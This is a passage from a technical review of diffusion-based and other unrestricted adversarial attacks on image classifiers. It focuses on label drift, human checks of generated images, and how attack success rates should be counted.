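Chen and colleagues also attacked the hardened CelebA classifier of Song and colleagues without starting from photographs. They report a success rate of 99.1%, compared with 91.1% for the GAN code search, and a time per image of 12.8 seconds, compared with 23.6. Their images also had a better FID, an automatic measure of how far a set of generated images is from a set of real ones (8.4 versus 15.6, where lower is better).

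The two success rates measure different things. The 91.1% is the share of images that crowd workers assigned to the intended class. Chen and colleagues describe no human labelling in the main paper, so their 99.1% appears to be the share of images the classifier misclassified. By that measure, the code search would score 100%, since it returns only images that fool the classifier. The better FID suggests that the diffusion images are more realistic, but FID doesn't measure whether a face meant to be female still looks female.

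The main paper reports no human check of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images either. Their labels are more reliable, because the attack restores much of a labelled photograph and the perceptual distances are small. But the mask is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because it comes from the classifier under attack. If that classifier recognises boats partly by the surrounding water, the mask keeps some of the water fixed and lets part of the boat change.

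### Guiding the sampling from noise

Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, object that PGD steps disturb the denoising process and spoil the pictures. Their attack uses no photograph and no ball. The attacker picks an intended class y and a wrong label y_a, lets the diffusion model take an ordinary step towards an image of y, and then moves the resulting image x to a new position x′:

$$x' = x + s\,\sigma^2 g, \qquad g = \nabla_x \log p_f(y_a \mid x)$$

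p_f is the classifier's probability for the wrong label, σ² is the variance of the noise in that step, and s sets the strength.

The formula comes from Bayes' theorem. An ordinary denoising step draws the next image from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The attacker would like to draw from the same distribution restricted to images that the classifier labels y_a, which means multiplying the density by p_f(y_a | x). Close to μ, the logarithm of p_f is roughly a straight line with some slope g. In one dimension, the exponent of the product is then

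$$-\frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + g(x-\mu) = -\frac{(x-\mu-\sigma^2 g)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant}$$

This is the same normal distribution with its mean shifted by σ²g, so adding σ²g to an ordinary sample gives a sample from the distribution the attacker wants.

The approximation requires the classifier's probabilities to be meaningful on half-denoised images, but ordinary classifiers aren't trained on them. Dai and colleagues accept that the guidance therefore has little effect in the early, noisy steps. To avoid this problem, they also compute the classifier's gradient on the finished image, add it to the starting noise, and generate again, up to ten times for MNIST and five for ImageNet.

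On two adversarially trained MNIST classifiers, AdvDiff succeeded 88.6% and 86.5% of the time, compared with 79.4% and 75.1% for the GAN code search. On adversarially trained ImageNet versions of ResNet50 and WideResNet50-2, it succeeded 92.4% and 90.6% of the time. Dai and colleagues' own version of AdvDiffuser reached 90.6% and 88.9% on the same two networks, well below the rates Chen and colleagues report for theirs.

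It is unclear how robust the ImageNet targets were. Dai and colleagues report that AutoAttack fooled the hardened ResNet50 only 56.2% of the time at radius 8/255. That would leave about 44% accuracy at twice the usual ImageNet radius, more than any of Chen and colleagues' ImageNet targets kept at 4/255. AutoAttack also failed on 4.9% of images against an undefended ResNet50, which it normally fools on almost every image. It may have been run below full strength, or the starting images may have been unusually easy to classify, since Dai and colleagues generated them with a diffusion model.

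Twenty participants looked at 50 MNIST images from each method and marked those that showed a different digit from the intended one. They did so in 102 of 1,000 judgements for AdvDiff and 425 of 1,000 for the GAN code search. If those shares apply to the attacks on the hardened LeNet5 network, the success rates fall from 88.6% to about 80% for AdvDiff and from 79.4% to about 46% for the code search.

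The 42.5% is far higher than the rate Song and colleagues found for their own method, about 15% of whose images aimed at a hardened MNIST classifier were rejected by workers. The two groups used different implementations and asked different questions, and 50 images per method is a small sample. Dai and colleagues judged the quality of the ImageNet images with automatic scores, not human participants.

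### Attacks as sampling from a product of distributions

Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2023), in *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*, published at NeurIPS 2024, put perturbation attacks and generative attacks in one formula. They describe an adversarial image as a sample from the product of two distributions:

$$p_{\text{adv}}(x \mid x_{\text{ori}}, y_{\text{tar}}) \propto p_{\text{vic}}(x \mid y_{\text{tar}})\; p_{\text{dis}}(x \mid x_{\text{ori}})$$

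The "victim distribution" p_vic is high for images to which the classifier gives the wrong label y_tar. The "distance distribution" p_dis is high for images that resemble the original x_ori. If p_dis is a normal distribution centred on the original, taking logarithms gives the classic objective of fooling the classifier while keeping the squared L2 distance small. Zhang and colleagues replace the normal distribution with a generative model trained on variations of the original image, so the model determines what counts as similar.

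The MNIST experiments use an energy-based model, which assigns low numbers to likely images and high numbers to unlikely ones. A separate model is trained for each original digit on shifted, rotated, scaled and warped copies of it. The target was the adversarially trained network of Madry and colleagues, and the attack produced 1,800 images, one for each wrong label of each of 200 original digits.

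The white-box success rate was 100% only because the procedure discards every candidate that doesn't fool the network. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many they discarded. PGD, without this selection, succeeded 25.3% of the time.

They handle labels more carefully than most papers in this literature do. They tuned each attack so that about 90% of its images kept the original digit, then compared the success rates. Five annotators classified the images, and 92.6% of those from the new method kept their label, compared with 88.4% for PGD.

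They also tested the same images on Wong and Kolter's certified network without using its gradients, and it misclassified 39.2% of them. Even if these include all of the 7.4% that no longer match their labels, the network still got about 32% of the images wrong when the label was valid.

On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a diffusion model on each of 1,000 photographs, using gradients only from an undefended ResNet50. They then tested the resulting images on three adversarially trained networks from 2017 to 2020. At the strongest setting, the attack succeeded between 44.2% and 51.4% of the time on these networks. Annotators saw each original next to its attacked version and had to say which one a computer had modified. At the same setting, they were wrong 25.4% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This test measures how noticeable the changes were, but annotators were not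 asked what the images showed, so it does not check whether the images still belonged to their original class.

### Gradients of hardened classifiers

Zhang and colleagues also drew samples from the victim distribution alone, with no original image. The samples were vague digit-like shapes with an ordinary classifier, but clear digits of the target class with the adversarially trained one. Pushing an image towards a wrong label therefore tends to add visible features of that class to the image when the classifier is robust. Zhang and colleagues saw traces of the target digit in their early MNIST images, and switched to a loss that stops pushing once the wrong label has the highest score.

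*NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) describes the opposite problem for ordinary classifiers. The diffusion model keeps the image close to natural pictures, while the classifier's gradient pulls it to the nearest image that gets the wrong label, which is usually an imperceptible perturbation away. The paper finds that images generated with and without AdvDiff's guidance differ by such a perturbation. On this account, a diffusion attack on an undefended network is often just an Lp attack on a generated picture.

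These findings mean that a high success rate on an undefended classifier is a poor guide to success on hardened ones, because adversarial training removes many of the nearby failures that the attack exploits. Human labels also matter more on hardened classifiers, where the gradient is more likely to change what the picture shows. AdvDiffuser fits this pattern only in part. Its perceptual distance on ImageNet rose from 0.03 for the undefended network to 0.05 for the hardened ones, which is too small a change to make the picture show a different animal.

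### Attacks from 2025

Newer attacks try to produce visible, meaningful changes instead of hidden perturbations. NatADiff gives the classifier an estimate of the finished image instead of the noisy one, and averages the classifier's output over transformed copies, because fragile perturbations rarely survive such transformations. It also steers the diffusion model towards both classes at once. If v_y is the direction that makes an image look more like the true class y, and v_{y∩ỹ} the direction that makes it look like y and the wrong class ỹ together, the guidance is

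$$(1-\mu)\,\omega\, v_y + \mu\,\rho\, v_{y \cap \tilde{y}}$$

where μ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance, and ω and ρ set the strengths. Collins and colleagues base this on natural test errors, in which a classifier relies on context. Their example is a classifier that uses the sea as a cue for "shark" and gets a shark lying on sand wrong. Mixing in features of the wrong class makes such errors more likely, but it may also produce pictures on which people disagree. The paper's headline results are white-box success on a par with earlier attacks and better transfer between architectures, and neither is a claim about hardened classifiers.

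*SemDiff* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025), from a different group than AdvDiff, edits the innermost features of the diffusion network, where changes affect content more than texture. It trains a small network for each attribute, such as "strong jawline", then searches for a combination of slight attribute changes that fools the target classifier. An auxiliary classifier must still recognise the intended class, as in the GAN code search.

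Several of SemDiff's attributes describe the wrong class. To make a classifier call a dog a cat, it can add cat-like fur, pointed ears and a short snout. The attack penalises large changes, but making a dog look more like a cat is the most direct way for the image to lose its intended label, and the measures of naturalness are all automatic.

SemDiff's defence tests include only one adversarially trained classifier, a version of Inception-ResNet-v2. It misclassified 64.9% of SemDiff's ImageNet images crafted against a ResNet50 and 63.8% of those crafted against a vision transformer. AdvDiffuser's success rates in the same test were 59.4% and 60.2%, far below the 99% or more that AdvDiffuser reached with direct access to stronger classifiers.

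*ScoreAdv* (Huang and Tang, 2025) combines parts of the 2023 attacks. It uses AdvDiff's guidance formula and also updates the starting noise. Like AdvDiffuser, it blends in a noised photograph, using a mask from a method that needs no gradients. With gradient access, ScoreAdv fooled ResNet50 on 97.6% of images, VGG19 on 100% and Inception-v3 on 93.4%. All three are ordinary ImageNet classifiers, so Collins and colleagues' caution applies to these rates.

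*Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) tests its attack on a newer adversarially trained vision transformer, ViT-B-CvSt, among other targets. The attack builds its images on an undefended ViT-B, without access to the target's gradients.

### Today's leading and certified classifiers

None of the results above on hardened models involve the current RobustBench leaders, which are the CIFAR-10 model of Bartoldson and colleagues and the MeanSparse Swin-L on ImageNet. AdvDiffuser's ImageNet targets date from 2019 and 2020 and kept 29% to 38% accuracy at 4/255, while the best entries now keep roughly 59% to 62%. GA-PGD's success on the older models suggests that a large enough change would defeat the newer ones too, but these papers don't show how large it would have to be or whether the image's original label would still be correct.

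There is even less evidence on certified classifiers. Besides Zhang and colleagues' test on Wong and Kolter's network, the AdvDiff paper reports a test on a 2019 ImageNet classifier with randomized smoothing. The attackers generated their images using an undefended ResNet50 and had no access to the smoothed classifier. AdvDiff's images fooled the smoothed classifier 47.6% of the time, and images from an untargeted version fooled it 82.8% of the time.

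AutoAttack's images, made the same way, scored 38.9%, and the GAN's scored 34.5%. Dai and colleagues don't report the smoothed classifier's error on unattacked images. Smoothing usually lowers accuracy considerably, so ordinary mistakes probably account for some of each figure. The 82.8% is too high to be explained by those mistakes alone, but the untargeted version also produced worse images, with an FID of 22.8 against 16.2, and nobody checked their labels.

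A direct test would require steering the diffusion model with gradients averaged over the noisy copies of an image that the smoothed classifier labels. The Shadow Attack of Ghiasi and colleagues used a similar method in 2020 to alter photographs, but none of the diffusion results above on certified classifiers used this averaging.

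## Checking that an image still shows its intended class

For most of the diffusion attacks described so far, nobody asked people what the finished images show. Where researchers did recruit people, they sometimes asked something else, such as which of two pictures a computer had modified. Papers on generated images tend to run together three questions:

- Can people recognise the image as a member of any class on the list?
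- Do they assign it to the intended class?
- Can they tell that someone altered or generated it?

Suppose an attacker searches for an image of a 5 that the classifier gets wrong. If the search produces a noisy but readable 5 and the classifier calls it an 8, the classifier has made a mistake, even though people notice the noise at once. If the search produces a neat 3, nobody notices anything odd, but a classifier that calls it a 3 is right. If the search produces a grey smear, the image has no correct label, so no prediction counts as a mistake.

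Whether the classifier made an error depends on the class people see in the image. Label drift occurs when this class, the oracle label, changes or is lost while the evaluation keeps using the intended label. The classifier can still be wrong after drift, for example if the attacker intended a 5, people see a 3, and the classifier predicts 8. An evaluation can count this error only if it records which class people chose, and most record only whether people confirmed the intended class.

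### Detectable changes

In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) measured how easily people notice an attack. With 346 participants, they tested six attacks on ImageNet photographs, three that recolour the picture and three that use a diffusion model. The attacks targeted an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Each participant saw 50 unmodified photographs and 50 attacked ones, and rated each from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real).

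The unmodified photographs averaged between 0.59 and 1.03 across the six experiments, and the attacked ones between −1.69 and −0.52. Fazlija and colleagues would have called an attack imperceptible if its average lay within 0.2 points of the average for real photographs, but the gap was at least 1.1 points in every experiment.

These ratings don't measure label drift, because participants never said what the pictures showed. The lowest-rated attack, Natural Color Fool, recolours regions of the photograph, so a lizard may turn garish red but is still recognisable as a lizard. Another attack, ACA, got a better rating (−1.16), but it builds a largely new picture that only loosely resembles the original and often shows the main object in an abstract way. ACA might well do worse than Natural Color Fool if people were asked to identify the class. An easily noticed change can matter to an attacker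 who has to get past a human guard, but if the image still shows its intended class, misclassifying it is still an error.

### Five test generators and 220 assessors

Software engineers have studied label drift more directly, because they use generated images to test classifiers and need to know which failures are real. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, compared five tools that produce misclassified images:

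- DeepXplore lightens, darkens or covers parts of an existing image.
- DLFuzz adds noise to an existing image.
- Sinvad changes one value at a time in a generative model's latent code.
- Feature Perturbations changes the output of a generative model's early layers.
- DeepJanus converts a digit to a vector drawing, moves its control points and turns it back into pixels.

Each tool made 100 images for MNIST and 100 for SVHN, all meant to show a 5. Every tool except DeepJanus, which cannot generate pizzas, also made 20 images for ImageNet, all meant to show a pizza. The classifiers were ordinary networks without adversarial training, and every image fooled its classifier by construction.

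Two Mechanical Turk workers judged each image, and 220 workers took part in total. For digit images, they chose one of the ten classes or said that the image was not a digit. For ImageNet images, they chose the intended class, the class the classifier had predicted, another real-world object, or no real-world object. Riccio and Tonella called an image valid if both workers put it in some class, and discarded it if only one did. In each table cell, the first figure is the percentage of the remaining images that were valid, and the second is the percentage of valid images that kept their intended label.

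| Tool | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81 / 92 | 77 / 79 | 90 / 94 |
| DLFuzz | 100 / 99 | 96 / 50 | 100 / 95 |
| Sinvad | 100 / 58 | 90 / 9 | 60 / 83 |
| Feature Perturbations | 99 / 54 | 81 / 46 | 100 / 100 |
| DeepJanus | 100 / 93 | 61 / 9 | not tested |

The two tools that use generative models almost always made readable MNIST digits, but only a little over half of these were still 5s. Sinvad's house numbers show this change of class most clearly. Both workers judged 67 of the 100 images to be house numbers, but only about six of those still showed a 5. Someone who checked only that the images looked like house numbers would have accepted many that the classifier may have labeled correctly.

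Riccio and Tonella think Sinvad does badly because it lets the generative model's internal values leave their training range, whereas Feature Perturbations keeps them inside it. That can't be the whole explanation, since Feature Perturbations also lost about half of the labels on both digit sets.

The tools probably didn't cause all of the label loss on SVHN. House numbers are blurry and often include parts of neighbouring digits, and the two workers agreed on validity for only 68% to 76% of the images. DLFuzz makes slight pixel changes, yet half of its valid house numbers lost their label. Song and colleagues reported how workers labelled ordinary MNIST digits, but Riccio and Tonella didn't do the same for unmodified house numbers, so the workers' ordinary error can't be subtracted.

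The ImageNet figures are based on very few images. The two workers agreed on only 10 of Sinvad's 20 images and judged 6 of those 10 valid, so the 60% in the table would be 30% if the other 10 counted as invalid.

In earlier work, Riccio and Tonella found that images made to fool a high-quality classifier were more likely to be invalid than images made to fool a poor one. Similarly, workers confirmed fewer labels for the digits of Dunn and colleagues when the target was the certified network. A search against a better classifier has to move further before it finds an error, which gives it more chances to change the image's class.

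### The same search with three generators

The five tools differ in both how they make pictures and which search method they use. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) removed the difference in search method by using the same one with a GAN, a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned for each task, and a variational autoencoder (VAE). A VAE uses one network to compress an image into a short code and another to rebuild the image from that code.

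The search starts from a code whose image the classifier labels correctly. It makes 25 variants by adding random noise to the code and generates an image from each. It scores each image by the classifier's probability for the intended class minus its highest probability for any other class. The search keeps the ten variants with the lowest scores, mixes them, and adds more noise to produce the next 25. If a round brings no improvement, the noise doubles. The search ends when a score turns negative, meaning the classifier has switched to another class, or after 250 rounds.

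Maryam and colleagues tried 100 starting codes per generator on each of five tasks: MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10, and the teddy bear and pizza classes of ImageNet. They used two initial noise sizes, one ten times larger than the other. Two Mechanical Turk workers judged each of the 364 misclassified images. The table gives counts for the larger noise, and its last column gives the share of all misclassified images that kept their intended label.

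| Task | Generator | Fooled the classifier | Valid | Kept the label | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | VAE | 99 | 73 | 36 | 36% |
| MNIST | GAN | 96 | 67 | 42 | 44% |
| MNIST | Diffusion | 87 | 35 | 12 | 14% |
| SVHN | VAE | 66 | 26 | 8 | 12% |
| SVHN | GAN | 83 | 30 | 15 | 18% |
| SVHN | Diffusion | 95 | 22 | 4 | 4% |
| CIFAR-10 | VAE | 39 | 12 | 4 | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | GAN | 69 | 22 | 5 | 7% |
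| CIFAR-10 | Diffusion | 87 | 54 | 37 | 43% |
| Teddy bear | VAE | 14 | 14 | 9 | 64% |
| Teddy bear | GAN | 85 | 71 | 23 | 27% |
| Teddy bear | Diffusion | 87 | 82 | 46 | 53% |
| Pizza | VAE | 25 | 20 | 15 | 60% |
| Pizza | GAN | 99 | 86 | 44 | 44% |
| Pizza | Diffusion | 73 | 73 | 63 | 86% |

Across all tasks, 1,104 images fooled the classifiers, and workers confirmed the intended label on 363 of them, about a third. Images on which the workers disagreed count as invalid here but are left out of the table of Riccio and Tonella's results, so the validity rates of the two studies aren't comparable.

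The diffusion model was the worst of the three generators on digits. On CIFAR-10 it was far ahead, and on ImageNet it produced the most images with a confirmed label. The GAN got worse from MNIST to CIFAR-10 and then recovered on ImageNet, where Maryam and colleagues used the much larger BigGAN. The VAE's high percentages on ImageNet mean little, since the classifier recognised only 14 of its 100 starting teddy bears and 25 of its pizzas. (The paper's text puts the diffusion model's lead over the GAN on CIFAR-10 at up to 32 times, but its table has 37 labels against 5.)

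The diffusion model's images did not drift more from their intended class on harder tasks. One reason may be that Stable Diffusion learned from colour pictures and, as Maryam and colleagues suspect, adapted poorly to small grey digits. Another may be that the classifiers get weaker as the tasks get harder, from 99.5% accuracy on MNIST to 75% on ImageNet. With the smaller noise, the diffusion search needed an average of 165 rounds to fool the MNIST classifier, 86 for CIFAR-10 and 48 for teddy bears, which suggests that errors lay closer to the starting image on the harder tasks.

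The study can't show whether drift is mostly due to the generator or to the distance the search has to travel. If the generator is the main cause, a better one will fix the problem. If distance is the main cause, hardened classifiers will produce more drift, and rates measured on ordinary networks will be too optimistic. Neither study tested a hardened classifier.

The larger noise did not consistently cause more drift. With the diffusion model, the share of images that kept their label fell from 23% to 4% on SVHN but rose from 37% to 43% on CIFAR-10. Pizza images also kept their label much more often than teddy bear images with the same model and classifier, so a rate measured on one or two classes is a poor guide to the rest of the 1,000.

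### Why automatic checks fail

Paying people to check images is slow, and most papers rely on a computed score instead. Riccio and Tonella tested two tools that engineers use to reject invalid images, DAIV and SelfOracle. Both train a VAE on the classifier's training images and reject a new image if its reconstruction error is above a cut-off. DAIV sets the cut-off at the value that best separates the training images from a set of foreign ones, such as pictures of clothing for a digit classifier. SelfOracle fits a curve to the errors on the training images and sets the cut-off so that it would reject 0.01% of them.

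The two validators agreed with people on 78% of images overall, but they sometimes failed badly. On the MNIST digits altered by DeepXplore, DAIV rejected 65 of the 75 images that people could read and accepted all 18 that they couldn't. DeepXplore often leaves a grey tint in the background, which people ignore but ordinary MNIST digits never have. It also turns some images almost entirely white or black, and these are probably easy to rebuild.

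On ImageNet, both validators accepted every image, including the six that people rejected. Their 87% agreement with people is the average share of valid images, so a validator that accepted every image regardless of content would have scored the same. More importantly, neither tool checks whether an image shows its intended class. Both accepted all of Sinvad's house numbers, though people confirmed few of them.

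The image quality scores in attack papers also don't measure whether an image still shows its intended class. FID doesn't use the intended labels, so shuffling them among the images would leave the score unchanged even if most labels became wrong. LPIPS measures only how far an attacked image is from its original, and that distance doesn't establish whether the class changed. Closing the open side of a 3 turns it into an 8 by changing only a few pixels, while a repainted car is still a car even though many pixels changed.

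These scores aren't a reliable guide to realism either. Fazlija and colleagues computed a Fréchet distance, the measure behind FID, with features from a newer network. By this distance, Natural Color Fool was the best of the six attacks and the method of Zhang and colleagues was the worst, but people had ranked the two in the opposite order.

#### Second-order adversarial examples

A second classifier can check whether an image still shows its intended class. The GAN code search used its auxiliary classifier this way on SVHN and CelebA, and other researchers use CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. But these classifiers are also neural networks, and they make mistakes.

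Attacks on language models have the same problem. They swap words in a sentence until a classifier changes its answer, and a second model checks that the sentence still means the same thing. In 2020, John Morris pointed out that some reported successes are errors by the second model, not the classifier. He called these second-order adversarial examples.

False successes can be common even when the check is good. Suppose a search finds 1,000 images that fool the classifier, but 900 of them no longer show their intended class. A check that accepts 95% of the images that still show it and 5% of those that don't will accept 95 of the first kind and 45 of the second, so almost a third of the "confirmed" successes are false. If the search also optimises against the check, as the code search does with its auxiliary classifier, it looks for images that the check wrongly accepts, and the 5% false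 acceptance rate rises.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*, reject CLIP as a judge for a related reason. They generate adversarial images from written descriptions, and argue that a test judged by CLIP is only valid on images that CLIP handles reliably. If an image fooled both the classifier and CLIP but people still recognised it, the evaluation would mistake it for label drift and discard a successful attack. They also avoid FID as a main measure because the network behind it is simple and an attack might fool it too.

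In one experiment, Hu and colleagues made images of police cars, ambulances, taxis and school buses to fool one version of CLIP, then asked other models which of the four each picture showed. Counting only images whose unattacked version the model classified correctly, the attack fooled five other versions of CLIP between 28% and 63% of the time, and two larger models that answer questions about pictures, LLaVA and Qwen, 22% and 35% of the time. Replacing CLIP with a bigger model therefore reduces the problem without removing it. No people labelled these images, so some of the failures may be images that no longer show their intended class.

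Hu and colleagues compare each attacked image with an ordinary one instead of using a judge. The diffusion model generates the two together, and the attack must stay within a fixed L2 distance of the ordinary image during sampling. An attack counts as a success only if the target classifier labels the ordinary image correctly and the attacked image incorrectly. If the two images are also similar by LPIPS, Hu and colleagues assume that the attacked image still shows the intended class.

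The unattacked twin is a good control because it shares the attacked image's prompt and starting noise, but it doesn't replace human labels. The method assumes that the attack doesn't add features that change the class, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluation may still be inadequate. The assumption is most doubtful for hardened classifiers, because following their gradients tends to add visible features of the wrong class to the image.

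They also point out that ImageNet's classes are often so narrow that an error means little. Under the original labels, calling a great white shark a tiger shark counts as a successful attack. They therefore grouped related classes and counted a success only when the prediction fell outside the group. With images made on a ResNet50, their average success rate across six classifiers, one of them a ResNet50, fell from 62.0% to 47.9%. Narrow classes also make human labeling difficult, since few people can tell the two sharks apart.

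### Label drift inside the Lp ball

Researchers usually reuse the original label for an Lp-attacked image without checking it. Bartoldson and colleagues, whose 2024 model leads the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, ran a small study in which people labelled the AutoAttack images that had fooled their best model. From this, the researchers estimated that people would reach only about 90% accuracy on images attacked this way. They attribute the shortfall to attacked images that no longer match their original labels.

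CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, so shifting every pixel by 8 steps can blur the few details that separate a cat from a dog. The attack also follows the gradients of a hardened model, which point towards visible features of another class, as Zhang and colleagues saw on MNIST.

100% robust accuracy at radius 8/255 is the wrong goal for the leaderboard, because a classifier that kept the original label on every image in the ball would be wrong on some of them. The leading model fails on about 26% of test images under attack. If people fail on about 10%, and only because those images no longer show their original class, then such images account for more than a third of the model's failures, and the model is about 16 points below human performance. These numbers are rough because the study was small.

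Both AutoAttack images and generated images drift, but at very different rates. At most about 10% of all CIFAR-10 test images drift under AutoAttack, while in the benchmark of Maryam and colleagues about two thirds of the generated images that fooled the classifier failed the label check.

### A checking procedure

The studies above suggest a procedure that a research group can carry out in a few days:

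1. Draw a random sample from the images that fooled the classifier, with the same number for each intended class, because success rates can differ a lot between classes, as they did for Song and colleagues' digits. Take no more than one image from each starting code or photograph, because images with a common origin tend to drift together.
2. For each class, generate the same number of images without the attack, using the same generator and settings. If possible, use the same starting noise, as Hu and colleagues do. Add some ordinary test images with known labels.
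3. Shuffle everything and show the images one at a time. Raters should not know the intended label, the classifier's prediction or which images someone attacked. Ask "What does this show?" and never "Is this a 5?", which invites a yes.
4. List every class if there are about ten, and add "none of these". With 1,000 classes, list the intended class, the predicted class and several similar ones in random order, followed by "another object" and "nothing recognisable". Merge classes that ordinary people can't tell apart.
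5. Collect five labels per image and use the class that at least three raters chose. If no class gets three votes, or "none of these" does, record the label as unconfirmed and keep the image in the denominator.
6. Report how many attacked images kept their label and how many controls did, each with a confidence interval.

The unattacked controls separate the attack's effect from the generator's ordinary mistakes, blurry images and careless rating. If workers confirm the intended class in 96% of the controls and 80% of the attacked images, the attack accounts for about 16 percentage points of the 20% they didn't confirm.

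A majority vote of five raters is much more reliable than requiring two raters to agree. Suppose each rater independently labels a clear image correctly 90% of the time. Two raters will both be right on only 81% of images, but at least three of five will be right on 99%. A study that required both of two raters to choose the intended class would count almost a fifth of its images as drifted even if none had. Discarding the images raters disagree on doesn't solve this, because ambiguous images are the most likely to have drifted.

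The raters need checking as well. Fazlija and colleagues mixed in three badly corrupted photographs and three images with a written instruction to choose a particular answer. They excluded anyone who failed two or more of the six. They also screened for colour-blindness and tested whether participants understood the task. In their first experiment, 38 of the 128 people who signed up failed one of these checks.

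#### How many images

The sample has to be large enough for the result to mean something. If a share p̂ of n images kept their label, a 95% confidence interval for the true share, known as the Wilson interval, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

This version works for small samples and for shares close to 0% or 100%, where the simpler textbook formula is unreliable. The table shows what it gives for some of the results above and for two possible study sizes.

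| Result | Share kept | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| VAE teddy bears, 9 of 14 | 64% | 39% to 84% |
| Feature Perturbations pizzas, 20 of 20 | 100% | 84% to 100% |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 71% to 87% |
| 320 of 400 | 80% | 76% to 84% |

A sample of 400 gives a confidence interval of about five points either way in the worst case, when half the images drift. With 400 controls at 96%, the 16-point difference in the example has an interval of roughly 12 to 20 points, which is narrow enough to show that the attack causes drift.

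Here n is the number of images, so five labels on each of 80 images give n = 80, even though there are 400 ratings. The interval accounts only for sampling error, not for bias from a leading question or a class list without "none of these".

Collecting five labels for each of 400 attacked images and 400 controls requires 4,000 judgements. The SCOOTER participants took six to eight seconds per image and earned a base rate of £9 an hour. At that pace and rate, the judgements would take seven to nine hours of rating time and cost £60 to £80, plus platform fees and screening costs. Choosing among ten classes may take a little longer than judging whether a picture is real.

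## Counting successes against a fair baseline

Even after people have confirmed what the images show, an attack's success rate depends on which images the researchers count in the total and how much freedom they gave the attack. The 88.8% success rate that Song and colleagues report against Wong and Kolter's certified digit classifier is easy to misread, because readers naturally compare it with the classifier's proven error limit of 5.8%.

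### Dividing by different images

The two figures are fractions with different denominators:

$$\frac{\text{images that people assigned to the intended class}}{\text{generated images that the classifier had already got wrong}} = 88.8\%$$

$$\frac{\text{test images without a certified correct prediction}}{\text{all test images}} = 5.8\%$$

Song and colleagues write that 88.8% of their samples "are able to fool this defense", but every sample fools it by construction. The 88.8% doesn't measure how hard it was to find the valid pictures. It could be the same for a classifier that withstood 999 of every 1,000 starting codes as for one that withstood none.

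Even unattacked images could score well by this measure. The Wong and Kolter network misclassifies 180 of the 10,000 unmodified digits in the MNIST test set (1.80%). Workers who labelled those 180 would probably agree with the known label on most of them, although digits that a good network misreads are more likely to be hard to read. The "success rate" for these unattacked digits could be close to the attack's own.

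The difference between 88.8 and 5.8 therefore isn't the share of anything. The right comparison for the 5.8% is the share of valid generated digits that the classifier gets wrong after a fixed number of attempts each. Song and colleagues don't report how many starting codes their search discarded, so that share can't be calculated from their paper.

The code search has no limit on attempts, and the number of attempts greatly affects the chance of success. An attack that works from only 5% of starting codes has a 5% chance of succeeding with one attempt, but a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts.

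Dunn and colleagues also had workers label only images that already fooled the classifier. For each pair of intended and wrong labels, they generated images until they had 200 successes or 100 seconds had passed. They found no image of a 0 that the classifier called a 1, and left that pair out of the results. Counting that pair as zero would lower their targeted average of 80% by less than a percentage point, but a pair with 2 successes would look the same in the results as a pair with 200.

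### Images the classifier already gets wrong

The denominator also matters for ordinary Lp attacks. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) computes the attack success rate over the images that the classifier got right before the attack, but computes accuracy under attack over all images. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) divides successes by all images and treats the result as robust accuracy from the attacker's point of view. *RobustBlack* (2024) notes that the success rate equals 100% minus robust accuracy only if the classifier makes no mistakes on unattacked images.

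Certified classifiers usually misclassify many unmodified images, so an attack's success rate depends on which images are counted. The verified CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench gets 44.73% of unmodified images right and 32.64% under attack. The attack's success rate is therefore 67.4% over all images, but only 27.0% over the images the model originally got right. An attack that returned every image unchanged would score 55.3% by the first measure and zero by the second.

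Fazlija and colleagues' definition of an unrestricted adversarial example requires the classifier to have labelled the original correctly and the original to have exactly one correct label. Without the second requirement, if a photograph showed both a dog and a ball, an attacker could claim a success by moving the prediction from one correct label to the other.

### A worked example

In this invented example, an attacker generates an image from each of 1,000 starting codes before attacking anything. Forty of the images don't show the intended class. Another 60 do, but the classifier already misclassifies them. The attack fools the classifier on 810 of the remaining 900, and people confirm the intended label on 567 of those.

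| What the researchers count | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every image whose prediction differs from the intended label | (810 + 60 + 40) / 1,000 | 91% |
| Fooled images among those the classifier got right beforehand | 810 / 900 | 90% |
| Confirmed labels among all images that fool the classifier | (567 + 60) / 910 | 69% |
| Fooled images with a confirmed label, among those the classifier got right beforehand | 567 / 900 | 63% |

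The naive 91% is the result of counting all 40 bad images as successes, although the classifier may have labelled some of them correctly. The 69% follows the method of Song and colleagues. The 63% is the best measure of what the attack achieved, because it excludes the generator's mistakes and the classifier's ordinary errors, and an image counts as a success only if people still see the intended class.

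None of these rates is defined the same way as the proven 5.8%, which includes the classifier's ordinary errors. The closest equivalent in the example is 627 errors on the 960 images that showed the intended class at the start, or 65%. It should be reported with the classifier's error on the same images without an attack, which is 60 out of 960, or 6%. The 65% covers only one attack with one budget, whereas a certificate covers every attack inside the ball.

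The 63% counts all 243 images that lost their label as failed attacks, including any whose new class the classifier also gets wrong.

### Attacks with the same freedom

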